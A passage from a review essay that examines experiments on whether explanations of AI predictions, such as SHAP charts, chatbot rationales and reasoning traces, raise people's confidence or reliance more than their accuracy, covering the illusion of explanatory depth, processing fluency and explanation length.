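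The agents who had seen no explanation expected to get 54.2% of their predictions right, but got 10.8% right. Those who had seen the plots expected 43.7% and got 14.4%. The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the fall in confidence was significant. Overconfidence fell from 43.3 points to 29.3, a clear improvement, but the agents still greatly overestimated their own skill.

In a second experiment in April 2025, 152 finance and insurance workers (after exclusions) predicted whether borrowers had repaid loans. Explanations cut overconfidence from 11.8 points to 4.2, again mainly by lowering confidence. This time participants also rated their confidence for each loan, so the researchers could measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones.

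The researchers sorted the loans by how well a separate group of people had predicted them. Explanations reduced average confidence from 67.5% to 61.0% on the harder loans and from 69.8% to 66.2% on the easier ones, so the confidence gap between the two grew from 2.3 points to 5.2. This suggests that people became somewhat better at recognising the cases they would get wrong, although it doesn't directly compare each person's right and wrong answers. But they also became too doubtful about the easier loans, which people got right about 80% of the time.

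Estate agents who had seen the plots delegated 54% of their predictions to the model, compared with 41% in the other group, and the average error across all the apartments fell from about €335,000 to €184,000. The model alone would have had an average error of about €114,000.

Von Zahn and colleagues argue that confidence fell here because people saw from the plots that the model weighed things differently from them, and so doubted their own approach. In the second experiment, confidence fell among people who said the model's approach was unlike theirs and hardly changed among those who said it was similar. But the researchers asked about similarity only after showing the plots, and did not vary it themselves. People who were already unsure of their method may have been quicker to see a difference.

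The set-up also differs from most AI advice because participants decided whether to delegate each case before seeing the model's prediction or any explanation of it. They rated how well they would do unaided. A loan officer in this position has no prediction to agree with, only a general picture of how the model works. That picture can remind the officer of something they have been ignoring, whereas an explanation of a particular prediction can make the prediction seem well supported.

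The estate agents who saw the plots became less sure of themselves but trusted the model more, by 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. An experimenter who had asked only about trust would have reported that explanations raise confidence.

### Where the effect appears

These experiments disagree partly because they asked about confidence in different things.

| Experiment | Explanation | Confidence in what? | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy |
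|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Conduct Authority | Features, their importance and direction | Challenging a wrong decision | 72% to 78% felt confident | 3 points lower |
| Cohen and colleagues, staged puzzles | Heatmap or rationale for one answer | The answer just given | 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 | None detected |
| Warren and colleagues | Rationale for one verdict | Using the verdict or doing more research | None detected | No detected change in use of the AI |
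| Von Zahn and colleagues, estate agents | Plots of the whole model | One's own unaided predictions | 54.2% to 43.7% | None detected |

Whether confidence rose or fell seems to depend more on what people were asked than on the type of explanation. In both the credit experiment and the estate-agent experiment, the explanations described how a model used its inputs in general, but confidence rose in one and fell in the other. Confidence rose when people saw an AI's decision and said how sure they were of their response to it, and fell when they estimated their own ability without seeing the AI's answer.

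The task also matters, mostly because it affects how much people can check. Someone looking at a heatmap of an abstract puzzle has few ways to tell whether the explanation is good. Someone reading about four answer options on the LSAT can compare each one with the question, and someone checking a news claim can open the source. In the LSAT experiment, accuracy rose so much that a large rise in confidence would have been justified. Repeating that experiment with a confidence rating after every question would be useful.

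The increases in confidence are modest, and they were measured on rating scales that cannot show whether people ended up too confident. Only the experiments by von Zahn and colleagues measured confidence and accuracy on the same percentage scale, and in those experiments explanations reduced overconfidence. There is reasonably good evidence that explanations can raise confidence without raising accuracy, but much weaker evidence that they leave people more confident than their accuracy justifies.

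## Do people mistake an explanation for an understanding of the model?

An explanation of one prediction can leave people feeling that they know how the whole model works. Researchers often suggest that explanations make people overconfident because of the illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that one understands something in more detail than one does. People do seem to overrate their understanding of AI models, but the evidence that explanations cause this is much weaker, partly because people already rate their understanding highly before they see any explanation.

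### The original experiments

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion in 2002, in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*. They had people rate their understanding of something, try to explain it, and then rate their understanding again. In the version described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. For four of the items, they explained the mechanism step by step in writing, answered a question that required understanding it, read an expert's explanation, and then rated their understanding again.

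People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain. Someone who felt sure they understood zippers, for example, might find they couldn't say how the slider makes the teeth lock together.

Ratings fell consistently for devices and natural phenomena. But Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* reports that Rozenblit and Keil found little or no drop for facts, procedures and stories. People who said they could cook pasta or retell a film mostly still said so afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil concluded that the illusion is more specific than general overconfidence, and that writing out a causal explanation is what dispels it. Later experiments have cast doubt on both conclusions.

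People in these experiments were overconfident before they received any explanation. The illusion can therefore account for overconfidence caused by AI explanations only if seeing an explanation makes the illusion worse.

### How a SHAP chart could make it worse

Rozenblit and Keil proposed four sources of the illusion. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) applies two of them to SHAP, and the other two also fit.

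One source is that people who can name the parts of a system think they know how the parts work together. A SHAP chart supplies the names, along with a number for each, but it leaves out how the features interact. Suppose two invented models estimate the risk that a borrower will default:

| Applicant has | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 12% | 12% |
| Past debt collections only | 22% | 12% |
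| Heavy credit use only | 22% | 12% |
| Both problems | 32% | 32% |

In model A, each problem adds 10 points. In model B, neither matters alone, but together they add 20. Take an applicant with both problems, and suppose that SHAP fills in unknown features with the values of the applicant who has neither. The bar for debt collections is the average of what they add without heavy credit use and what they add with it:

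- Model A: (10 + 10) / 2 = 10 points
- Model B: (0 + 20) / 2 = 10 points

The bar for heavy credit use is also 10 points in both models, so the two charts are identical. But if the applicant paid down the credit, the estimate would fall to 22% in model A and 12% in model B. A loan officer who has read the chart correctly can't tell which model produced it, but may still feel able to say what would happen, as some of Xuan and colleagues' interviewees did.

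People also overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen. With the chart on the screen, the officer can see exactly what each feature contributed. Later, the officer may remember only a rule, such as "debt collections are bad", and apply it to applicants for whom it is wrong. Chromik and colleagues expect people to notice such inconsistencies only when they try to explain the whole model.

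A third source is that people don't know what a complete understanding of a complex system would look like. People can easily check whether they know the capital of France, but it is much harder for them to check whether they know how a random forest (a model that combines the votes of many decision trees) assesses loans. SHAP bars add up exactly to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which could make the explanation look complete.

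The last source of overconfidence is a lack of practice at explaining. People regularly recall facts and follow procedures, but they seldom have to explain a complex system from start to finish. A loan officer can consult SHAP charts for years without anyone asking them to explain the model, and so may never discover the gaps in their understanding.

All four sources make it plausible that a chart could give people a false sense of understanding. A simpler possibility is that people and researchers mean different things by "understand". *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker. They want to know which buttons to press, not how short-range radio works. A loan officer who claims to understand a model may likewise mean only that they know how to use its output, and they may be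 right.

### A test with SHAP

Chromik and colleagues tried to avoid this ambiguity by defining the points on their seven-point scale. A 1 meant people thought they could name the features the model used and what it predicted. A 4 meant they thought they understood the relative importance of the features. A 7 meant they thought they understood the effects of individual feature values and possible interactions between them.

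Participants acted as private lenders on a fictional crowd-lending site. A random forest estimated the risk of default from seven features, such as credit history and number of dependents. A table showed 16 loan requests, with each cell coloured red if its value raised the estimated risk and blue if it lowered it. People could hover over a cell to see its SHAP value, load another 16 requests, or make up a request and see the prediction.

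The researchers recruited 40 people through a university mailing list and supervised them by video. Another 107 people, recruited through the online platform Prolific, worked unsupervised. Most people in both groups said they had no practical knowledge of AI.

The online group first spent about five minutes looking at the predictions without explanations. Both groups then explored the coloured table for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked, and took a test in which they predicted its output. Finally, they saw their scores, the model's actual predictions and the SHAP values for those predictions. They rated their understanding after each stage.

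| Mean rating (1–7) after | University group (40) | Online group (107) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Explaining the model in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. In six, participants chose which of five ranges the model's prediction would fall into, and in the other two, they chose which of three requests the model rated most or least risky. Guessing would give an average score of 6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3, which the researchers report as 1.86. The university group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66. Both did significantly better than chance, but only by about one question.

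Between the exploration stage and the end of the study, 63% of the university group and 72% of the online group lowered their ratings of their own understanding. Chromik and colleagues conclude that people overestimate the understanding they gain from SHAP because of the illusion of explanatory depth.

### How much of the overconfidence came from SHAP?

Most of the online participants' confidence came before they saw any SHAP values. After a few minutes with 16 rows of data and the model's predictions, they rated their understanding at 4.33 on average. On the researchers' scale, that rating means they believed they understood the relative importance of the features. Exploring the SHAP values then raised the average by 0.42 points, a statistically significant increase.

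Even the 0.42-point rise in how well people felt they understood the model may have been justified. Nobody took the test before seeing the SHAP values, so we don't know whether their actual understanding rose too. If they would have scored, say, 1.9 before and 2.66 after, they had good reason to feel they understood more, but not if they would have scored 2.66 both times. The rise could also have come from spending more time with the loan requests, and no group spent the same extra time without explanations to rule this out.

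The size of the overestimate is also hard to judge, because the ratings and the test scores are on different scales. The test was demanding too, because the requests in its two comparison questions differed only in features with a medium or low average effect. Someone who had correctly identified the most important feature could still have got both questions wrong, and might reasonably have given themselves a 4.

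The timing of the drop in the online group's ratings also fits poorly with the illusion. In Rozenblit and Keil's account, people should lose confidence when they try to explain the model and find that they can't. But writing an explanation lowered the group's average rating by only 0.14 points, which was not significant, and taking the test left it unchanged. The rating then fell by almost a full point when people saw their scores.

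Anyone who expected to do well on a test and scored 2.66 out of 8 might then rate their own understanding lower. General overconfidence would produce the same drop, and so would a test that was harder than it looked. In the online group, even people who answered five of the eight questions correctly lowered their ratings on average, which suggests that they had expected to do better.

The university group fits the original account better. After writing their explanations, 48% of its members lowered their ratings, and the group's average rating fell by 0.65 points. Chromik and colleagues think the moderator's presence encouraged people to reason carefully, whereas the online participants relied on quick impressions. The time spent on the task supports this. The university group explored the SHAP values for an average of 9.8 minutes and wrote for 10.9, compared with 3.8 and 6.7 for the online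 group.

But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups. The university participants may already have been more self-critical, or may have wanted to seem modest in front of a moderator. Lack of practice in explaining things is a less likely reason for their ratings, because almost three-quarters of them said they often explained complex things to others.

Six of the university participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments show more directly how people misread the explanations. One decided that credit history affected the prediction regardless of the other features, then loaded more requests and found an exception. Others remembered only part of a pattern, such as self-employed people in rural areas being high risk, and missed that another feature, such as gender, also mattered. Some expected each feature to move the prediction steadily in one direction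 and called the model illogical when it didn't.

These are the errors one would expect from a chart that leaves out interactions. All six people realised that interactions existed but misjudged how much they mattered, so their illusion was less complete than if they had believed the bars showed everything. Chromik and colleagues suspect that the online group was less aware of interactions, but they collected no think-aloud comments from that group.

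These participants were all laypeople. Specialists may reason differently, but Chromik and colleagues cite earlier work in which even data scientists took such charts at face value.

### Explaining a zipper can make people doubt their knowledge of snow

Work on everyday objects raises a more basic problem with the method. If trying to explain a zipper lowers people's ratings of how well they understand zippers because it reveals gaps in their knowledge of zippers, it should not change how well they think they understand snow.

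*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered experiments that tested this with 240, 327 and 264 online participants from the United States and Canada. Each person rated their understanding of six things, explained at most one of them, and then rated all six again. In the first two experiments, all six were mechanical devices. The third also included snow, earthquakes, immigration and trade with China. In the last two experiments, a control group described a bedroom in writing instead of explaining anything.

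| Average drop in rating (1–7 scale) | Thing explained | Things not explained | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 0.39 | 0.54 | no control group |
| Second experiment | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Third experiment | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

After trying to explain one thing, people also lost confidence in their understanding of things they hadn't tried to explain, and this drop was at least as large as the drop for the thing they had. Meyers and colleagues caution against concluding that the drop is larger for unexplained things, because the pattern varied from item to item. In the third experiment, people who explained speedometers then felt they understood speedometers slightly better and everything else less well.

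The control group's ratings also fell, by about half as much as the explainers' in the second experiment, even though describing a bedroom can't reveal a gap in anyone's knowledge of zippers. Meyers and colleagues suggest that people may reconsider when asked the same question twice, or may assume that their first answer was too high. People might also change their idea of what "understanding" means between the two ratings. The researchers tried to prevent this in the second and third experiments by telling people from the start to consider whether they could give a full causal explanation, but ratings still fell.

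Wilson objects that people rated all six items on one page after explaining only one, which may have encouraged them to compare the items and adjust their ratings together. In a separate experiment, Wilson had people explain six devices and rate twelve. Ratings fell more for the unexplained devices than for the explained ones, so the result does not depend on explaining just one thing.

Meyers and colleagues propose two explanations for this. People may hold many separate illusions, so that failing to explain one thing makes them doubt the rest. Or they may be overconfident in general, and a difficult task may lower their confidence. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a University of Waterloo thesis supervised by two of Meyers's co-authors, takes a middle position. It argues that failing to explain something exposes gaps in people's knowledge of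 it and also makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things.

The best evidence for the compromise comes from an analysis in which ChatGPT scored the quality of people's written explanations. The more people had overrated their ability to explain an item, the more they lowered their rating of it, but only for the item they had explained. This suggests that people notice specific gaps in their knowledge as well as losing confidence generally. General overconfidence also does not easily explain why the thesis's participants showed no illusion about common procedures, a result Rozenblit and Keil had also found.

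A drop in rated understanding is therefore a poor measure of how much someone had misunderstood an AI model. Chromik and colleagues had no control group that wrote about something unrelated. In their online group, ratings fell by 0.14 after people wrote about the model, no more than the drops of 0.15 and 0.19 among people who typed out the description of a bedroom. The comparison is rough because the scales and tasks differ. Still, it gives little reason to think that the online participants discovered anything about the model by trying to explain it, though the university group's drop of 0.65 is harder to dismiss.

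These experiments study how confidence falls, whereas the claim is that AI explanations raise it. Even if the university group did find real gaps in its knowledge, its false sense of understanding might have come from the predictions, the familiar subject of loans, or people's general tendency to overrate themselves. A better test of SHAP's effect would compare people who had seen its explanations with people who had not.

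### The same text, with and without a chatbot

The preprint *Overconfidence without Understanding* uses separate groups but a different kind of explanation. 102 university students explained the answers to four questions. One group first asked a custom version of ChatGPT, whose answers the researchers had controlled in advance. A second group received the same texts directly, and a control group received nothing. Students predicted how well they could explain each answer, wrote their explanations, and then rated them.

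The chatbot group had the largest gap between the prediction and the later self-rating. That group also wrote less accurate explanations than the students who received the texts directly, according to human coders and automated measures.

Both groups read the same texts, so differences in content or writing style cannot explain the result. This makes the comparison cleaner than in most chatbot experiments. But asking a chatbot differs from receiving a text in several ways. The students who asked may have read less carefully because they expected to be able to ask again, or they may have mistaken the chatbot's knowledge for their own.

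Some evidence supports this second idea. Wilson describes experiments from 2016 in which people rated their understanding of made-up phenomena more highly after being told that scientists understood them and that the information was easy to get. People seem to have trouble separating what they know from what others know. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that easy access to answers from AI could strengthen this confusion, especially if people mistake a shallow answer for a deep one. If so, a loan officer might feel knowledgeable just because an explanation was available, even without opening it. Researchers could test this by showing people a button that promises an explanation and asking them to rate their understanding before they can press it.

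The chatbot group's gap may have been larger because those students were more confident at the start, or because they had learned less, wrote worse explanations and so rated them lower at the end. Only higher confidence at the start would mean that the chatbot had inflated their confidence.

The experiment also concerned people's understanding of a subject, not of the AI. The students read what ChatGPT wrote about a topic, so the results don't show whether they thought they knew how ChatGPT had produced it. Someone could learn from a rationale why a loan applicant is risky without thinking they understand how the language model works.

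### A chatbot that explained loan decisions

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, studied explanations of a model and used a language model to deliver them. They had 306 Prolific participants decide whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants answered alone, saw the prediction of a model that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their answers.

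One of the five groups saw no explanations of the prediction. Another had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP, a decision tree and the smallest change to the application that would reverse the prediction. The other three got the same kinds through chatbots. The first chatbot had fixed menus, and the second also prompted people to compare their own criteria with the model's. The third was built on GPT-4 and let people ask questions in their own words.

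| | No explanations | Dashboard | Menu chatbot | Menu chatbot with prompts | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Gave up a wrong answer when the model was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer when the model was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Overall accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |

Explanations made people follow the model more, including when their own answer had been right and the model's was wrong. In those cases, the GPT-4 group kept the right answer only 11% of the time, the lowest rate of any group. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because the extra mistakes roughly offset the extra corrections.

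He and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, and that more natural conversation strengthened it. But they proposed this after seeing the results, and the experiment did not measure the illusion. No participant explained the model and then rated their understanding again, or predicted their score on a test of how it worked.

The ratings they did collect only partly fit the illusion. People who used the dashboard or either menu chatbot found the model more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did. Higher ratings of understanding and trust also correlated with more overreliance. However, the GPT-4 group, which overrelied most, tended to rate the model as less understandable and predictable than the other groups with explanations did. That difference was not significant, but we would expect the GPT-4 group to give higher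 ratings if a stronger illusion had caused its extra overreliance.

The researchers also report that the GPT-4 group had the worst "objective feature understanding" of the groups given explanations. To measure this, they asked people which three features had most influenced their own decisions and compared the answers with SHAP's ranking of the features for the model. This tests whether people used the same criteria as the model rather than whether they understood it, so someone who knew exactly what the model relied on, and thought it was wrong to do so, would get a low score.

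Other factors may also explain the GPT-4 group's results. Its members may have found the fluent text persuasive. They may also have been tired, since they took 62 minutes on average, compared with 34 for the dashboard group and 22 for the group without explanations. GPT-4 also selected which explanations to use in its replies, so some people may have seen little of the SHAP ranking.

### What a direct test would need

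Schuff and colleagues' comparison of heatmaps with bar charts is still the best evidence that explanations can make people feel they understand more when they don't. It doesn't show why felt and tested understanding differed, though heatmaps may have been easier to read.

To test the illusion directly, researchers could show one group a model's predictions and another group the same predictions with SHAP values, for the same length of time. Both groups would then estimate how many of eight new predictions they would get right, and take the test. Expected and actual scores would be on the same scale, as in von Zahn and colleagues' experiments. If the SHAP group overestimated its score by more than the other group did, the explanations would have inflated its sense of understanding.

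To test whether people had mistaken the bars for the model's mechanism, the researchers could use two models like those in the table above, one with an interaction and one without. The charts would look the same, so people should feel equally sure about both models. If they had mistaken the bars for the mechanism, they should make more errors about the model with the interaction, but only on questions where one feature changes and the other does not. If they were just overconfident in general, there would be no reason to expect the extra errors on those questions in particular.

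## Do explanations convince because they are fluent or long?

An explanation may make people confident simply because it reads well. Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easy information feels to take in, and experiments suggest that people can mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Language models write smooth prose whether or not they are right, so fluency is an obvious possible cause of overconfidence. But the best-known evidence about AI concerns the length of explanations, and long explanations usually take more effort to read than short ones.

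### From easy reading to confidence

Suppose the loan officer's software adds a sentence below the SHAP chart: "The applicant has recent debt collections and little unused credit, so default is likely." The officer notices, perhaps only faintly, that the sentence is easy to take in. Familiar and true statements also tend to be easy to take in, so the officer mistakes the ease for a sign that the sentence is true, or that they have understood the case. They then feel surer about refusing the loan. On this account, a clumsier sentence giving the same reasons should convince the officer less.

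In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz tested whether people are more likely to believe statements that are easier to read. They showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that stood out well or poorly against a white background. People judged the clearly visible statements true more often than chance, but not the fainter ones. The colour of the type has no bearing on whether such statements are true, so legibility itself seems to have affected the judgments. Ten years later, Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer reviewed many experiments of this kind and argued that different sources of ease, such as clear type and simple wording, affect judgments in similar ways.

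*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) cites both papers in a discussion of language models that simulate people. It warns that articulate reasons can make a senseless decision look rational. It also points out that high plausibility ratings for bad decisions don't prove that fluency misled the raters, who may just be lenient. The same applies to AI explanations, because someone who believes a fluent but wrong explanation might also have believed it if it had been clumsily written.

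A bolder claim, that hard-to-read text makes people think harder, has not held up. In 2007, Alter, Oppenheimer and two colleagues gave students trick questions, including one about a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs $1 more than the ball. (The ball costs 5 cents, but 10 cents comes to mind first.) Students made fewer mistakes when the type was hard to read. But in 2015, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found no effect on how many problems people solved. Hard-to-read type slowed people down slightly, with little sign that it made them reason more carefully, so using it for AI explanations is not a reliable way to make them safer.

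This doesn't refute Reber and Schwarz, who studied whether people believe a statement, not how well they solve problems. But it gives little reason to hope that an awkwardly written explanation would prompt the loan officer to check the model's work.

The feeling of ease is also hard to isolate. In *Using Processing Fluency as a Metric of Trust in Scatterplot Visualizations* (2022), people rated charts as less trustworthy when the researchers had camouflaged them to make them harder to read. But in a separate experiment, people did not perform significantly worse with the camouflaged charts or report putting more effort into them. The experiments therefore don't show that difficulty caused the lower trust.

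### Longer explanations and higher confidence

The main study of explanation length is *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each of the 301 participants, all in the United States, read 40 questions with the model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The study therefore measured confidence in the model's answers on the same scale as their accuracy.

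The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, which participants never saw. For multiple-choice questions, they measured confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the four options. For trivia, they asked GPT-4o whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

They used two measures. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0 is perfect. AUC measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' default explanations:

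| | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, readers | AUC, model | AUC, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people reading the explanations could barely tell them apart. On the multiple-choice questions, readers were mostly too confident.

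Part of that overconfidence may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted an even spread of model confidence, so they included more hard questions than a random sample would. GPT-4o answered 85% of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those used in the experiment, so someone with an accurate idea of its usual performance would have looked overconfident. Question selection can't explain all of the overconfidence, because PaLM2 was about as accurate on the selected questions (50%) as on the full set (51%), and its readers had the largest calibration error.

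The first experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show that the explanations raised confidence. A second experiment, with 179 people, comes closer to showing this. The researchers had the models write responses at three lengths and three levels of certainty. Long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest responses were about nine words long and gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Participants saw all nine combinations, each on different questions.

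People were more confident in the model's answers when the explanations were long than when they were short. The data were 25 times as likely if length made a difference as if it didn't. People were also more confident with a short explanation than with no reasons, and the evidence for that was even stronger. But long explanations didn't help them tell which answers were right. AUC, which measures how well people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the statistical test favoured no difference.

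Readers also responded to wording, so they were evidently paying attention to at least some of what they read. For all three models, "I am not sure" lowered their confidence and "I am sure" raised it. The researchers had assigned these phrases regardless of the model's actual confidence, which probably made wrong answers harder to spot at every length. When they kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69. Those figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers tuned the matching rule on the same data, but they report that the results didn't depend heavily on the exact rule.

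### Length is not the same as ease

Steyvers and colleagues think people read the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, attributes the same result to "fluency and length", which together make a text seem authoritative. Koch also suggests that a fluent explanation can make people overrate their own understanding. That may be true, but Steyvers and colleagues measured readers' confidence in the model's answers, not in their own understanding.

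Length can also reduce fluency, because a 115-word explanation takes more effort to read than a 34-word one. If ease of reading were all that mattered, the longer explanations should have been less convincing. Oppenheimer found in 2006 that needlessly complicated words made readers think a writer less intelligent. Steyvers and colleagues cite that paper to support the idea that longer text seems more credible, but it fits better with the idea that readers judge difficult text less favorably.

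A longer explanation may be easier to follow because it fills in steps that a short one skips, so fluency could still explain the result. However, the researchers didn't ask people how easy the explanations were to read.

People may instead treat length as a sign of expertise, assuming that someone with a lot to say knows a lot. Or the longer explanations may have contained better reasons. One question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5's short, confident explanation said that they would have the same velocity. The long one added that they had different masses and so could not have the same kinetic energy or momentum, which rules out the other options. It is reasonable to become more confident after reading that. Changing the length evidently also changed the content when the researchers asked the model for explanations that sounded unsure.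 The short one cast doubt on option A and named D as the correct answer, while the long one concluded that A was most likely.

To show that length alone matters, an experiment must add words without adding reasons. Steyvers and colleagues cite an experiment on peer reviews that did roughly this and found that longer reviews seemed more persuasive. But *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports a similar test with AI that found no effect of length. In that study, 752 online participants acted as hiring managers. They predicted whether each candidate should get the job, saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and could then change their answer.

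One group saw three separate lines of reasoning that each led to the recommendation. A second group saw only the first, and a third saw a spinner with the words "AI is thinking". The first line of reasoning was worded identically for both groups that saw it.

| Agreed with the AI's recommendation | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 candidates | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
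| Next 20, with extra information for the participant | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |

Seeing the AI's reasoning raised agreement with the AI, but extensive reasoning raised it no more than brief reasoning did. For the second set of candidates, participants also saw a rating of personality fit, and the researchers told them the AI did not have it. The rating improved accuracy in all three groups, by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning. People who saw the AI's reasoning seem to have made less use of the rating.

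Chen and colleagues measured agreement, not confidence, so the longer version could have made people surer without changing their decisions. The tasks also differed. The extra routes all led to the same recommendation about a candidate with two or three numerical ratings, and people may have felt that one route was enough. When an explanation is for an exam question on an unfamiliar subject, an extra sentence can tell the reader something new.

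### Reasoning traces are long but hard to read

Many language models now work through a problem in writing before answering, and some products show users this reasoning trace or a summary of it. Raw traces help separate the effects of length and fluency because they are long but unpleasant to read. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that the traces were repetitive and badly organised. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people found raw traces from DeepSeek R1 harder to interpret and more mentally demanding than summaries of them. If fluency drives acceptance, summaries should persuade people more than raw traces.

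*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* includes that comparison. The researchers chose high-school graduates and questions from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam so that participants could follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problem. Each participant judged eight of DeepSeek R1's answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Each group had 25 people.

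| Shown with the question | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The raw trace raised acceptance of right answers more than the summary did, which is the opposite of what should happen if fluency makes explanations convincing. The study had so few participants that the difference could easily be due to chance. According to the paper's abstract, traces increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct, but these figures show no increase for wrong answers.

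The last two rows are harder to explain by fluency. DeepSeek V3 wrote the arguments for and against the answers, presumably in similar prose, but people accepted fewer wrong answers when they also saw the arguments against them. The content of the arguments seems to have mattered more than their fluency.

One result fits the fluency account better. When people said a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted that answer 87% of the time, compared with 36% when they said it hadn't. They correctly judged 56% of the answers whose traces they found helpful and 67% of the others. A feeling of understanding could have led them to accept the answer. But they rated helpfulness after deciding, so they may also have called a trace helpful because they agreed with the answer.

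The format readers prefer may not be the most convincing either. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people reasoning from GPT-5 in six formats, including plain step-by-step text, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller problems. They used only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format, then inserted errors into some of the reasoning. People preferred the formats with plans and smaller problems but were better at finding errors in the plain step-by-step text. They also reported more nonexistent errors in the formats they preferred. If people liked those formats because they were easy to read, that ease did not make them accept everything they read.

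Visible reasoning can also change how people see the system. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot that, before replying, displayed emotionally supportive thoughts, thoughts that emphasised expertise, or no thoughts. What the chatbot displayed affected how much people trusted it and how empathetic it seemed. The conversations had no correct answers to check against, so the results don't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

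### Explanations with sources and contradictions

A chatbot's answer can also look convincing without much prose. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 US adults recruited online in August 2024. Each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers prepared responses with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity, and showed them to participants as coming from an AI called Theta. Theta was right half the time. Its responses came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources.

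| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Confidence when Theta was right (1–7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
| Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |

Adding an explanation to the answer raised people's average confidence in their own answers from about 4.7 to 5.4. Accuracy rose only from 44.5% to 47.7%, because the explanations led people to accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones. This is clearer evidence of rising confidence than most experiments offer. The questions were unusually misleading, however. The study used questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, and people found Theta's wrong answers more believable than its right ones even without explanations.

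Kim and colleagues suggest that people without the time or knowledge to check an explanation rely on superficial cues such as fluency. But in their experiment, three links raised confidence about as much as a paragraph of explanation. Fluent writing can't explain the increase from the links, since they add almost no prose and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. People may have assumed that an answer with sources had evidence behind it.

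The explanations for three of the twelve wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes just under half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. They also thought the contradictory explanations were slightly worse justifications.

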